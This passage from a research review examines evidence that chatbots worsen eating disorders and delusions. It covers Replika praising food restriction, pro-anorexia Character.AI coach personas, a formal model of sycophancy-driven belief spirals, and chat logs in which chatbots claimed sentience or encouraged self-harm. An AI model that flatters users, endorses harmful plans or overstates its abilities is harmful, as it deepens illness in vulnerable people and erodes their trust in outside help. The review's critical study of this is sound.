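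Tessa had been running for more than a year and had at first received good feedback. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, report NEDA's explanation that it had approved a chatbot that chose from a limited set of prewritten replies, and that its supplier had replaced this with a generative model without telling the charity. If that is right, the good feedback was for a different product. The public evidence against Tessa was a few people's conversations, which don't show whether anyone became more ill. But charities and clinics can learn from the case that a supplier's update may undo their safety checks.

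Early tests of general-purpose chatbots found a similar problem. In the winter of 2023–24, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 and an early version of Claude questions written for ten invented adolescents aged 10 to 15. Both chatbots discouraged crash diets and often said that health mattered more than appearance. But they also recommended smaller portions and exercise for managing weight, sometimes in the same conversation.

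Two of the invented adolescents were underweight, distrusted their parents and doctors, and wanted to lose weight in secret. The chatbots encouraged them to listen to their parents and talk honestly with them, the opposite of what Nora's forum would advise. Yet ChatGPT also told one of the two about the benefits of regular exercise. Neither chatbot asked any of the ten adolescents for more information or directed them to a regulated service such as the NHS. The study covers only 20 conversations with models that are now obsolete, so it is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is today.

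A few months earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023), a campaigning group, had drawn a much stronger conclusion, that popular AI tools were "encouraging and exacerbating eating disorders among young users". A test of the tools' output can support the claim that they encourage eating disorders, but not the claim that they made users' disorders worse.

### What specialists worry about

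Winecoff, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, and Klyman, a researcher at Stanford University, asked 15 specialists which replies could be dangerous. Most were clinicians or researchers, and Maxwell was among them. From the interviews they drew up seven categories of risk:

- giving generalised health advice
- encouraging disordered behaviour
- helping people conceal symptoms
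- creating material that glorifies thinness
- reinforcing negative beliefs about oneself
- focusing too much on the body
- spreading narrow ideas about who gets an eating disorder

A filter for open encouragement of self-harm would miss much of this list. Winecoff and Klyman point out that an early industry safety benchmark included eating disorders but explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image.

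*AI chatbots are helping hide eating disorders and making deepfake 'thinspiration'*, an article from The Verge, reports that the researchers identified risks in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat, and traced many of them to features that companies had added to keep people engaged. But interviews can't show how often these chatbots give harmful replies. Winecoff and Klyman also started recruiting with people they knew, and chose professional experts over patients and carers, who might have named other risks or described benefits.

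### Does the chatbot recognise who is asking?

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, built a test from the seven categories. One of the 15 specialists, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, is a co-author, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The researchers put 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three recent models with downloadable weights: Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6. The paper describes the forum both as a support forum and as a pro-anorexia community. Many of the people asking never said they were ill, though their slang or fear of gaining weight suggested it.

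The researchers asked each question once on its own and 16 times with a short invented profile of the user. Most of the profiles openly mentioned an eating disorder. Claude then graded every reply on each of the seven risks.

High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models were given only the question. When the profile mentioned an eating disorder, replies scored 10 to 14 points higher on a 100-point safety scale. The models could therefore produce safer replies, but often did so only when the user mentioned the illness. Nora may never mention hers, because people with eating disorders often see restriction as progress towards a goal rather than a symptom.

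The models did best at not helping users conceal symptoms, and worst at giving general health advice and at not encouraging disordered behaviour. This suggests they handle a suspicious request better than an ordinary-sounding one. The concealment result deserves some caution, though, because when a clinician checked the replies to 30 of the questions, concealment was the category in which Claude most often rated the risk lower than the clinician did.

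The average scores can also look more reassuring than they should. In each of seven categories, a reply gets two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. A reply that is high-risk in two categories and low-risk in the other five therefore gets 10 points out of 14, or 71%. With profiles attached, Qwen averaged 68%, Gemma 80% and GLM 83%.

Replies to users with a low body mass index scored about 15 points higher for safety than replies to users with a high one in two of the models, and 25 points higher in Qwen. Replies to women and to White users were also safer, but usually by less than five points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, White women. Some extra caution for thin users is reasonable, since further weight loss is more immediately dangerous for them. But people of any size can have an eating disorder.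 Relatives may already praise a larger person who restricts for losing weight, and if a chatbot does too, she has one less chance of hearing that something is wrong.

Across all seven categories, Claude and the clinician gave the same rating 74% of the time. Claude was too lenient in 18% of cases and too strict in 7%, so the models may be less safe than their scores suggest. But only one clinician took part, who saw the replies without the questions. The test also stopped after one reply, while a real user might push back or ask again.

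### Warnings and refusals

Dietary advice from a chatbot can be unsafe even when it follows a warning. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) found replies that first recommended a specialist and then gave the dietary advice anyway. Such replies were uncommon, but they may be especially misleading because the recommendation makes the advice look responsible.

The researchers combined descriptions of users with requests to make 11,712 messages, and sent them to three small models released in 2024. A clinician on the team rated 268 of the replies and judged 44.7% of them safe. About three-quarters of the rated replies were to messages that the team had made risky on purpose, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use. But two of the three models gave unsafe advice about 30% of the time even when the message contained no sign of an eating disorder.

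The clinician rated every complete refusal as safe, but a refusal is safe only in the narrow sense that it gives no bad advice. If Nora says she has anorexia and asks whether she may eat something ordinary, a refusal does not address the fear that made her ask. An anxious person could even read it as a sign that the food is dangerous. The specialists Pucci and colleagues consulted similarly said that a reply has to balance empathy with safety.

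The study's automatic count of refusals is less reliable than the clinician's ratings. Software recorded that Qwen completely refused 46% to 70% of the messages that described a risky user, but none of Qwen's 45 replies to such messages in the clinician's sample was a complete refusal.

The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never refused (0.04% of replies). The forum questions were different from Pucci and colleagues' messages, so this doesn't prove that models have become more willing to answer. But with so few refusals, the safety of these newer models depends almost entirely on the content of their answers.

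### How mirroring turns support into endorsement

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, one of the most popular companion chatbots, in conversations with nine simulated users. Eight of them had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for rejecting them.

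Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played all nine simulated users. The researchers set up Replika as a boyfriend or girlfriend, and each simulated user spent 40 exchanges getting to know it before raising a series of risky subjects. There were 25 of these scenarios, four for each type of user and five that every user went through. The researchers collected 1,674 exchanges and had GPT-5 label each of Replika's replies as harmful or harmless.

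Overall, 15.2% of the replies were harmful. The two simulated users with eating disorders fared worst, at 26.6%, compared with 14.5% for post-traumatic stress, 11.6% for depression and just over 7% for the other two types. Replika's replies were most often harmful in the scenarios about eating:

| What the simulated user wanted | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Encouragement to compensate for having eaten | 62.5% |
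| Reassurance after feeling judged for not eating | 62.5% |
| Support for a promise to restrict food | 56.2% |
| Help keeping the restriction from family | 43.8% |

None of the replies was harmful in the scenario where a depressed user said that others would be better off without them. Perhaps Replika handles talk of suicide more safely because it is easier to recognise as an emergency than talk of restricting food, which can sound like ambition.

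Replika almost always supported its users. Juneja and Lomidze sorted its replies into four types, and 91% of those to users with eating disorders were "supportive" or "mirroring". These replies offered sympathy or repeated the user's view. Replika changed the subject three times in 372 replies and set a boundary twice. All the harmful replies to these users were of the supportive type.

Whether Replika's supportive replies were harmful depended on what the user had just said. When simulated users with eating disorders said something constructive, 8% of the supportive replies were harmful, compared with 36% when they expressed a harmful belief and 74% when they planned to do something risky. Replika responded in much the same way each time, so the kind of support that works well in small talk became dangerous when a user announced a plan.

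In one exchange, a simulated user felt out of control after eating and wanted support for a plan to restrict food the next day. Replika sympathized and called the eating a "slip-up", which accepted the user's belief that it had been a failure. It then described the plan as making amends, praised the user's determination, and promised, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." The reply contained no dieting techniques and almost no factual claims, so a filter for dangerous information would probably have let it through.

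Another reply could have come from Nora's forum. The simulated user complained that other people didn't appreciate their discipline. Replika answered that people often misunderstand discipline, "especially when everyone around them is giving in to temptation". This praises the restriction and gives the user a reason to discount anyone who objects to it. One such reply is much less than the steady discrediting of outsiders that Nguyen describes, but it shows that mirroring a complaint about other people can produce some of the same distrust.

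Juneja and Lomidze then repeated the test on Character.ai, where people choose from a large catalogue of personas. They used two ordinary romantic partners and avoided the openly cruel personas. Of the 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful, and again harm was common when the chatbot supported a risky plan. The 35.7% covers all nine simulated users, so it can't be compared with Replika's rate for eating disorders alone.

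### How much weight the Replika figures can bear

The 62.5% figure comes from a small sample. The published percentages imply that each eating-disorder scenario produced about 32 replies, split between two simulated users, so roughly 20 replies were harmful. The replies also aren't independent, because after one reply offers support for a plan, Replika's later replies will probably support it too.

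The automatic labels are also less reliable than they look. Juneja and Lomidze checked 250 of GPT-5's safety labels by hand and agreed with 86.8% of them. But GPT-5 labelled only 15.2% of all replies harmful. If the sample had a similar mix, labelling every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. To judge the labels, readers need to know how many harmful replies GPT-5 missed and how many harmless ones it wrongly labelled harmful.

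A clinical psychologist helped only by choosing the most plausible descriptions of the simulated users. The two researchers, neither of whom is a clinician, developed the definition of harm themselves. A therapist might see some of the replies they counted as harmful differently, and might object to some they counted as acceptable.

The researchers designed the simulated users to remain at risk. They chose Gemini to play them partly because it would stay in the role without breaking off. A second program scored every message before it reached Replika and had Gemini rewrite those that drifted from the character or the scenario, about a quarter of them. On a standard questionnaire, both simulated users with eating disorders scored nearly three times the level that suggests a problem. A real person might be more ambivalent, change the subject, or take good advice.

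These choices make the study a stress test, which is how Juneja and Lomidze describe it. It is good evidence that Replika could endorse restriction repeatedly in a long conversation, and the quoted replies are clear enough for readers to judge without relying on GPT-5. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens to Replika's actual users. In *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, Burton quotes the public health researcher Rebecca Raeside making a similar point about a study of AI diet plans. Raeside said that teenagers hadn't written the prompts, and that those she works with often check what a chatbot tells them against other sources.

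### Early signs and open crises

A larger simulation suggests that chatbots do worst before a problem looks serious. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 18 reported cases of harm involving chatbots, three of them about anorexia. GPT-5 turned these cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and wrote messages in which each user's condition worsened in stages. For anorexia, the stages ran from unease about food to chronic illness.

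The researchers sent the messages to four models and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference. It judged that 90% of GPT-5's replies on anorexia improved the situation, compared with 81% of Gemma 3's and 62% of Llama 4 Maverick's. Hobbyists adapted the fourth model, Euryale, for role-play, and people often use it for companion characters. Only 26% of its replies across all the conditions improved the situation.

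The results by stage combine anorexia with the other conditions, such as depression, addiction and psychosis:

| Model | Replies that improved the situation at the first stage | At the fourth stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 49% |
| Euryale | 26% | 27% |

Three of the four models did better as the messages became more alarming. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models respond more safely to a stated illness than to hints of one. A chatbot may therefore be least helpful to Nora when her belief still sounds like a harmless opinion about self-control, which is also when it might be easiest to change.

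GPT-5 may have scored highest partly because the test favoured its style, since it wrote the users' messages and a smaller model from the same family marked the replies. This bias affects the comparison between stages within one model less. But all the messages were written in advance, so the simulated users became more ill however good the replies were. The study therefore can't show that bad replies made even the simulated users worse.

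"Real cases" also overstates the paper's evidence on anorexia. The paper describes only one anorexia case in detail, involving unnamed teenagers and personas on Character.AI, and lists only "potential" harm as the outcome.

### Characters that urge the behaviour

Those personas failed in a different way from Replika. On Character.AI, users can write a character and let others talk to it. According to Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, some characters posed as weight-loss coaches and others as guides to recovery. These characters recommended dangerous food restriction, confirmed users' distorted ideas about their bodies and discouraged them from seeking help. Pucci and colleagues trace the story to 2024 reporting by journalists including Maggie Harrison Dupré, who found pro-anorexia characters on the service.

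A chatbot playing a coach like this may be following its instructions perfectly. Training it to flatter people less wouldn't necessarily help, because the character can be harsh and still push the user towards starvation. It might even disagree with her if she says she wants to get better. The harm comes from the person who wrote the character and the company that hosts it.

A coach character can also influence someone who doesn't yet hold the belief, because it supplies a goal and a reason to pursue it, whereas Replika mostly repeated back what its simulated users had said. The characters that posed as recovery guides may be even worse, since a person could choose one because she wanted to stop.

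Neither simulation measured how such characters behave over a long conversation. Juneja and Lomidze picked neutral characters so that the toxic ones wouldn't inflate their results. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their models no character to play. The journalists' reports show that these personas existed, but not how many people used them or whether those people became more ill.

### What patients and clinicians describe

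Winecoff and Klyman summarise one of the few studies of real people with eating disorders, in which Choi and colleagues gave participants a chatbot for ten days to help them manage their condition. Participants valued being able to describe their experiences without being judged, but the chatbot sometimes reinforced their harmful ideas, for example by focusing on weight or supporting dieting. They trusted it a great deal, which may have made these replies harder to question. Ten days is too short to show whether the comfort or the bad advice has the greater long-term effect.

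Clinicians have mostly expressed concern. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) accepts that validation is a good tool for some problems but warns that engagement and validation are too often "dangerous accelerants for eating disorders". Castle Craig's *AI tools are reinforcing eating disorder behaviours in vulnerable women* calls for urgent clinical oversight of AI platforms, though Castle Craig has a commercial interest because it sells treatment for addiction and eating disorders. In December 2026, NPR's *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026) reported that chatbots' advice could be making eating disorders worse.

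Clinicians are well placed to notice when a patient starts quoting a chatbot to defend her diet, but not to judge how common this is. They see people who are ill enough to need treatment, and they are unlikely to meet someone whom a chatbot talked out of restricting food. If Nora's chatbot persuaded her to see a doctor, the doctor might never know unless she mentioned it.

### Chatbots built to help

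Some chatbots avoid mirroring because they can't write anything new. JEM, a rule-based chatbot, teaches people about body image and eating disorders and leads them through short therapeutic exercises. Its replies are scripted, as Tessa's originally were. If Nora told JEM that eating less proves her self-control, it could misunderstand her or offer an exercise that doesn't fit, but it couldn't compose a compliment on her discipline.

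Sharp and Hu (2026) evaluated JEM during six months of public use in Australia and Canada. The 230 people who filled in the main survey were highly satisfied and rated the chatbot as very easy to use. Other surveys asked people about their mood and body image immediately before and after an exercise. The changes ranged from very small to large, depending on the exercise and the measure.

People who dislike a chatbot tend to leave without filling in a survey, so these ratings of JEM are probably too high. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of an exercise from the effect of a few minutes' break. And feeling better at the end of a session is weak evidence of recovery, since Nora might also feel better after Replika praised her.

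A controlled trial by Heinz and colleagues offers stronger evidence, and it tested a chatbot that generates its own replies. The participants were adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of an eating disorder. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, reports that people in the trial who used the chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. (This is not the Cheng who led the research on sycophancy.) The result counts against the idea that any chatbot that generates its own replies will make vulnerable people worse.

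But a waiting list is a weak comparison. People who get a new treatment may improve partly because they expect to, or because someone is checking on them, while people on the list know they are getting no treatment. Being at risk is also different from having anorexia and wanting to keep it. For someone like Nora, a more useful trial would compare the therapy chatbot with the general-purpose one she already talks to at night, and would record what each chatbot wrote when she asked it to support her plan.

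## Can a user and a chatbot strengthen a false belief between them?

If a chatbot endorses a user's belief, the user may state it more firmly in the next message, which may draw a stronger endorsement. Researchers call this loop "belief amplification" and have studied it mainly in people with delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly regardless of the evidence.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) begins with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who used a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Torres may have reasoned badly, so Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether a chatbot could also lead a person who reasons perfectly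 into false beliefs.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

The model is a conversation about a question with one right answer, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, like two of the day's headlines.
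3. The chatbot sends her one message. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if that means inventing it.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that a reply is sycophantic rather than impartial, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Chandra and colleagues cite a study that puts the rate for leading models at 50% to 70%, though they offer this only as an order of magnitude.

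The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this message if the belief is true ÷ chance of this message if it is false)

In the simulations, each fact points to the right answer with probability 3/5 and to the wrong one with probability 2/5. The user at first assumes the chatbot is impartial, so a message that supports a belief multiplies her odds on it by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and a message against it divides them by 1.5. Each opposing message cancels one supporting message, so the total change in her odds depends only on the difference between the number of supporting and opposing messages.

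| Confirming messages minus opposing ones | Odds on the false belief | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

A user who starts out 50% confident in a false belief needs 12 more messages supporting it than opposing it to pass 99% confidence, the level at which Chandra and colleagues suppose that someone might act on a false belief. An impartial chatbot would rarely take her there, because three-fifths of its messages point to the truth. The chance that the false side ever gets 12 messages ahead is (2/3)¹², or less than 0.8%.

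Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates. Even at a rate of 0.1, users passed 99% confidence in the false belief more often than they did with the impartial chatbot. At a rate of 1, half of them did. The other half were moving toward equal confidence in the truth, because the chatbot doesn't favor either belief and only strengthens the one the user expresses. As in the DeepMind model of feeds, chance in the first few rounds can determine which belief the user adopts.

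The researchers also tried a chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user had said. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. The flattery therefore added to the harm done by the false information.

The paper treats its ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist spiraling. That goes too far, because this user reasons perfectly but from a mistaken assumption about how the chatbot picks its facts. Someone who ignored chatbots entirely would be a worse reasoner but would never spiral. Real people may also give later supporting messages less weight than the first, especially if the chatbot is repeating itself. The model does show that a person can fall into the loop without being ill or foolish.

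### Misleading someone with true facts

One safeguard is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose between the two facts it had drawn. Fewer users reached 99% confidence in the false belief than when the chatbot could invent facts, but the number still rose with the sycophancy rate.

The reason is clearest from the chance that the next message supports the false belief. These figures follow from the model's settings if the sycophantic chatbots flatter in every round.

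| Chatbot | If the user has just voiced the false belief | If she has just voiced the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

When the user voices the false belief, the truthful chatbot can support her unless both of its facts are evidence against it, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She therefore hears a supporting fact in 64% of those rounds. These facts are all true, but she mistakes them for a random sample. With ten facts to choose from instead of two, the chatbot could support her more than 99% of the time.

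The same figures imply a tipping point when a user is about 71% sure of the false belief. Below that, she voices the truth often enough that the truthful flatterer, on average, moves her back towards the truth. Above it, the flatterer moves her further away. This fits the experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which one-sided facts, more than validation, made people's opinions extreme.

### Telling the user about the flattery

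Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a major mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling. In other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others thought it was fine or even welcome.

To see whether better reasoning would help, the researchers told their ideal user that the chatbot might be flattering her, but not how often. After each message, she has to revise her views of the question and the chatbot together.

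The warning helped a great deal. Fewer users reached 99% confidence in the false belief at every sycophancy rate, but at rates from 0.1 to 0.5 the risk was still higher than with the impartial chatbot. A moderately sycophantic chatbot gives a user enough honest information that she can believe it agrees because she is right, not because it is flattering her. From a rate of about 0.6 the risk fell again, because the chatbot agreed so constantly that the user recognized the flattery, stopped learning anything from it and stayed close to even odds.

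Warning users and also barring the chatbot from making things up didn't remove the risk either. Warned users were more vulnerable to a truthful flattering chatbot than to one that made things up, probably because the truthful one sometimes had to contradict them and so looked fairer. In a similar result from economics, a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly how he selects his evidence.

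In some of these simulations, the remaining increase in risk was small. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase matters when a billion people use the product. That is true if real users behave like the simulated ones, but the simulated user has no friends, doctors or newspapers and can't close the app.

### A delusion for two

The model also leaves out the user's feelings about the chatbot. In *Technological folie à deux*, Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues argue that conversation can strengthen the belief behind the symptoms, such as a suspicion of being watched, and at the same time the belief that the chatbot is an understanding companion, which makes its replies harder to doubt. The user's next messages then carry both beliefs back to the chatbot and influence what it writes.

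The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition, *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the classic form, one person has the delusion first and passes it on to the other, who is often deferential. *Characterizing the spiral* accepts the comparison only as a metaphor, because a chatbot holds no beliefs and there is no dominant partner who already has a delusion to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues largely agree, and use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs.

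They also describe such a conversation as a "single-person echo chamber", in which the user meets "their own interpretations, distorted and amplified", with the appearance of confirmation from outside. This uses the term loosely, as does the "echo chamber of one" that Au Yeung and colleagues describe. But a diary lacks that appearance of outside confirmation. If Nora wrote her belief down every night, she would reread it in her own handwriting, whereas the chatbot restates it in new words and a confident voice.

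To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations about paranoia. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another copy played the chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Every conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a team lunch, then ran for ten turns. A third copy scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

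In simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot, paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, after the researchers controlled for the pairing of personas, the stage of the conversation and each party's own earlier score. But the same language model wrote and scored both sides, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. A model playing a worried user may echo the chatbot's paranoia simply because it continues whatever text it receives.

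Dohnány and colleagues say that we can learn little about human thinking from simulated users. They call many parts of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the loop is, either among people with mental illness or in general. Two of them have seen similar cases in their UK clinics, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't establish the mechanism.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

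Real conversations are harder to obtain. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues analysed logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of them belonged to a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, too many to read closely, so the researchers used a language model to check each message for 28 kinds of behaviour.

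More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, according to the paper's text, though a caption puts the figure at more than 70%. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attached grand significance to the users or their ideas. In 36.3%, it summarized what the user had just said, which the researchers also count as sycophancy. Therapists also do this to show they have understood, so the total probably overstates how often the chatbots flattered users.

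After a message expressing romantic interest, by either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, exaggerated its abilities or called an idea momentous. Such messages may keep people talking, but someone already attached to a chatbot will both declare it and stay longer, and the logs are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

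The chatbots were unreliable when users expressed suicidal thoughts, which happened in 69 messages. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The 19 logs would be the same even if a thousand other people had talked to the same chatbots for just as long and received the same flattery without being harmed. We therefore can't tell from them how many heavy users become deluded, or whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in harmless ones. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they counted also occur in conversations without delusions.

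Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, and later models may be safer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a test in which a chatbot talks with a simulated user for 20 turns. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on this test and pushed back more, though GPT-5 itself graded the replies. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in their participants' chats with GPT-5, but they had too few of these chats to compare the models.

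### Who was influencing whom?

The 19 users might have become deluded whatever the chatbot wrote, with the chatbot only echoing them. Several of the same researchers tested this possibility on almost the same messages in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026). They built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much worse.

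A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect lost half its strength in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long, and after about two turns it was the stronger effect.

The chatbot's earlier messages had the strongest influence on its own later ones. That effect took about two and a half turns to halve, and it built up over successive delusional messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it. Flattery may therefore explain only part of the problem. If Nora's chatbot has praised her plan once, that praise may lead it to stay consistent and praise the plan again, even if she has begun to have doubts.

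The chatbot's estimated influence on users was usually modest. Its earlier messages raised the odds that a user's message would be delusional by at least 65% in about 30% of cases, but at least sevenfold in fewer than 1%.

Mehta and colleagues observed only the order of messages, so they don't claim to have proved causation. If a user and a chatbot keep discussing one strange theory, each one's messages may predict the other's simply because the subject hasn't changed. The labels also describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. When the researchers checked a sample, human raters disagreed with the software about roughly a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional.

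### Patients and prevalence

Doctors' case reports include a diagnosis and a medical history, which the logs lack. Shah and Morrin's patient, the man who had taken several drugs before his long conversation with ChatGPT, refused the antipsychotic prescribed in the emergency department and said that the chatbot's advice had influenced him. When he asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT answered that his state was too vast for most people to hold and that "systems react instead of understand". This gave him a reason to discount his doctors, which brings the conversation closer to Nguyen's echo chamber than agreement alone would. He recovered after his care plan banned ChatGPT, but he had also stopped taking drugs and received medication and therapy.

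*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later called it "a replacement friend". She also had a family history of mood disorder, had been bullied and probably had a viral infection. Doctors eventually diagnosed bipolar disorder.

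Cause and effect are just as hard to separate in the case described in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026). The patient, aged 19, was already receiving treatment for psychosis, with limited success, when his parents noticed he was becoming more secretive. He had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. That might have kept his delusions going, but withdrawal from other people is also a common symptom of psychosis. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, no published case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

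Hospital records give some idea of how often doctors notice the problem. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of these cases, and had set off an illness in a previously healthy person in only three.

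For 17 of the 28, this was a first episode of psychosis. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable when the illness is beginning. Doctors may also ask more questions and write more down when they first meet a patient. The total is probably too low, because the search could find a case only if someone had mentioned the chatbot and a clinician had recorded it.

Healthcare in Europe reports that a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found signs of possible harm from chatbots in 38. The apparent harm involved delusions in 11 patients, the largest group, and a feeding or eating disorder in five. According to Fortune (2026), the records also described 32 cases in which a chatbot had relieved loneliness. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the team, still advises caution for people with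 severe illnesses such as schizophrenia, which is sensible because relief from loneliness doesn't offset a worsening psychosis.

Chatbot companies can see far more conversations than any hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, though the groups overlap. OpenAI gave no figure for eating disorders.

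OpenAI explains that those estimates are fragile because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. If one user in 10,000 has a condition and the detector wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000, it will flag about ten healthy people for each ill person. More importantly, OpenAI counted users who showed signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to it, and many would have been ill without ChatGPT. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but they counted patients whose notes linked a chatbot to worse symptoms.

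### Would the loop work on Nora's belief?

Apart from the five Danish patients, none of this evidence concerns eating disorders. Nora's belief also doesn't fit the model neatly, because it mixes facts with values and self-image. Only the factual part, that restricting food does her no harm, has a right answer that evidence could favour by 3/5 to 2/5.

Praise contains no such evidence. If Nora's chatbot writes that it admires her discipline, an ideal reasoner learns nothing about whether restriction is safe, so her odds stay the same. Yet replies of this kind were the dangerous ones in the Replika simulations. If they affect Nora, they probably do so by making her feel admired or less alone with her plan, and the model includes neither feeling.

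Nora may also have held her belief strongly for years before she first typed it. Suppose she is already 99% sure that restriction is harmless. She passed the model's danger line before she used the chatbot, so the loop can't have taken her there, but it could keep her there. An impartial chatbot in the model would need about 60 messages, on average, to bring her back to even odds. If the chatbot instead flattered her in 60% of its replies, using only true facts, about 54% of its messages would support her belief while she remained that certain, and she would tend to stay where she was. For someone like Nora, the chatbot may do harm by preventing a recovery that impartial replies could have started.

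The methods in the chat-log studies would probably miss this. Mehta and colleagues counted a message as delusional if it endorsed something impossible or highly implausible by ordinary standards. Nora's belief is neither, since many people admire restraint around food. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that when a previously healthy person develops strange beliefs with a chatbot, social influence and overvalued ideas may be better comparisons than schizophrenia. Overvalued ideas are beliefs that dominate someone's life but are less detached from reality than delusions. That description fits many eating disorders, though the paper doesn't discuss them.

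The emotional tone may also differ. Many of the 19 users came to believe they had made great discoveries, and their chatbots agreed. Nora is more likely to write that she has failed. A flattering chatbot might tell her she hasn't, which could help her. Or, like Replika, it might console her by praising her next plan to restrict her eating.

Chandra and colleagues mention a human parallel that seems closer to her case than *folie à deux*. In co-rumination, adolescent friends keep going over and validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed, even if neither believes anything false.

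## Which features of a harmful community carry over to a one-to-one conversation?

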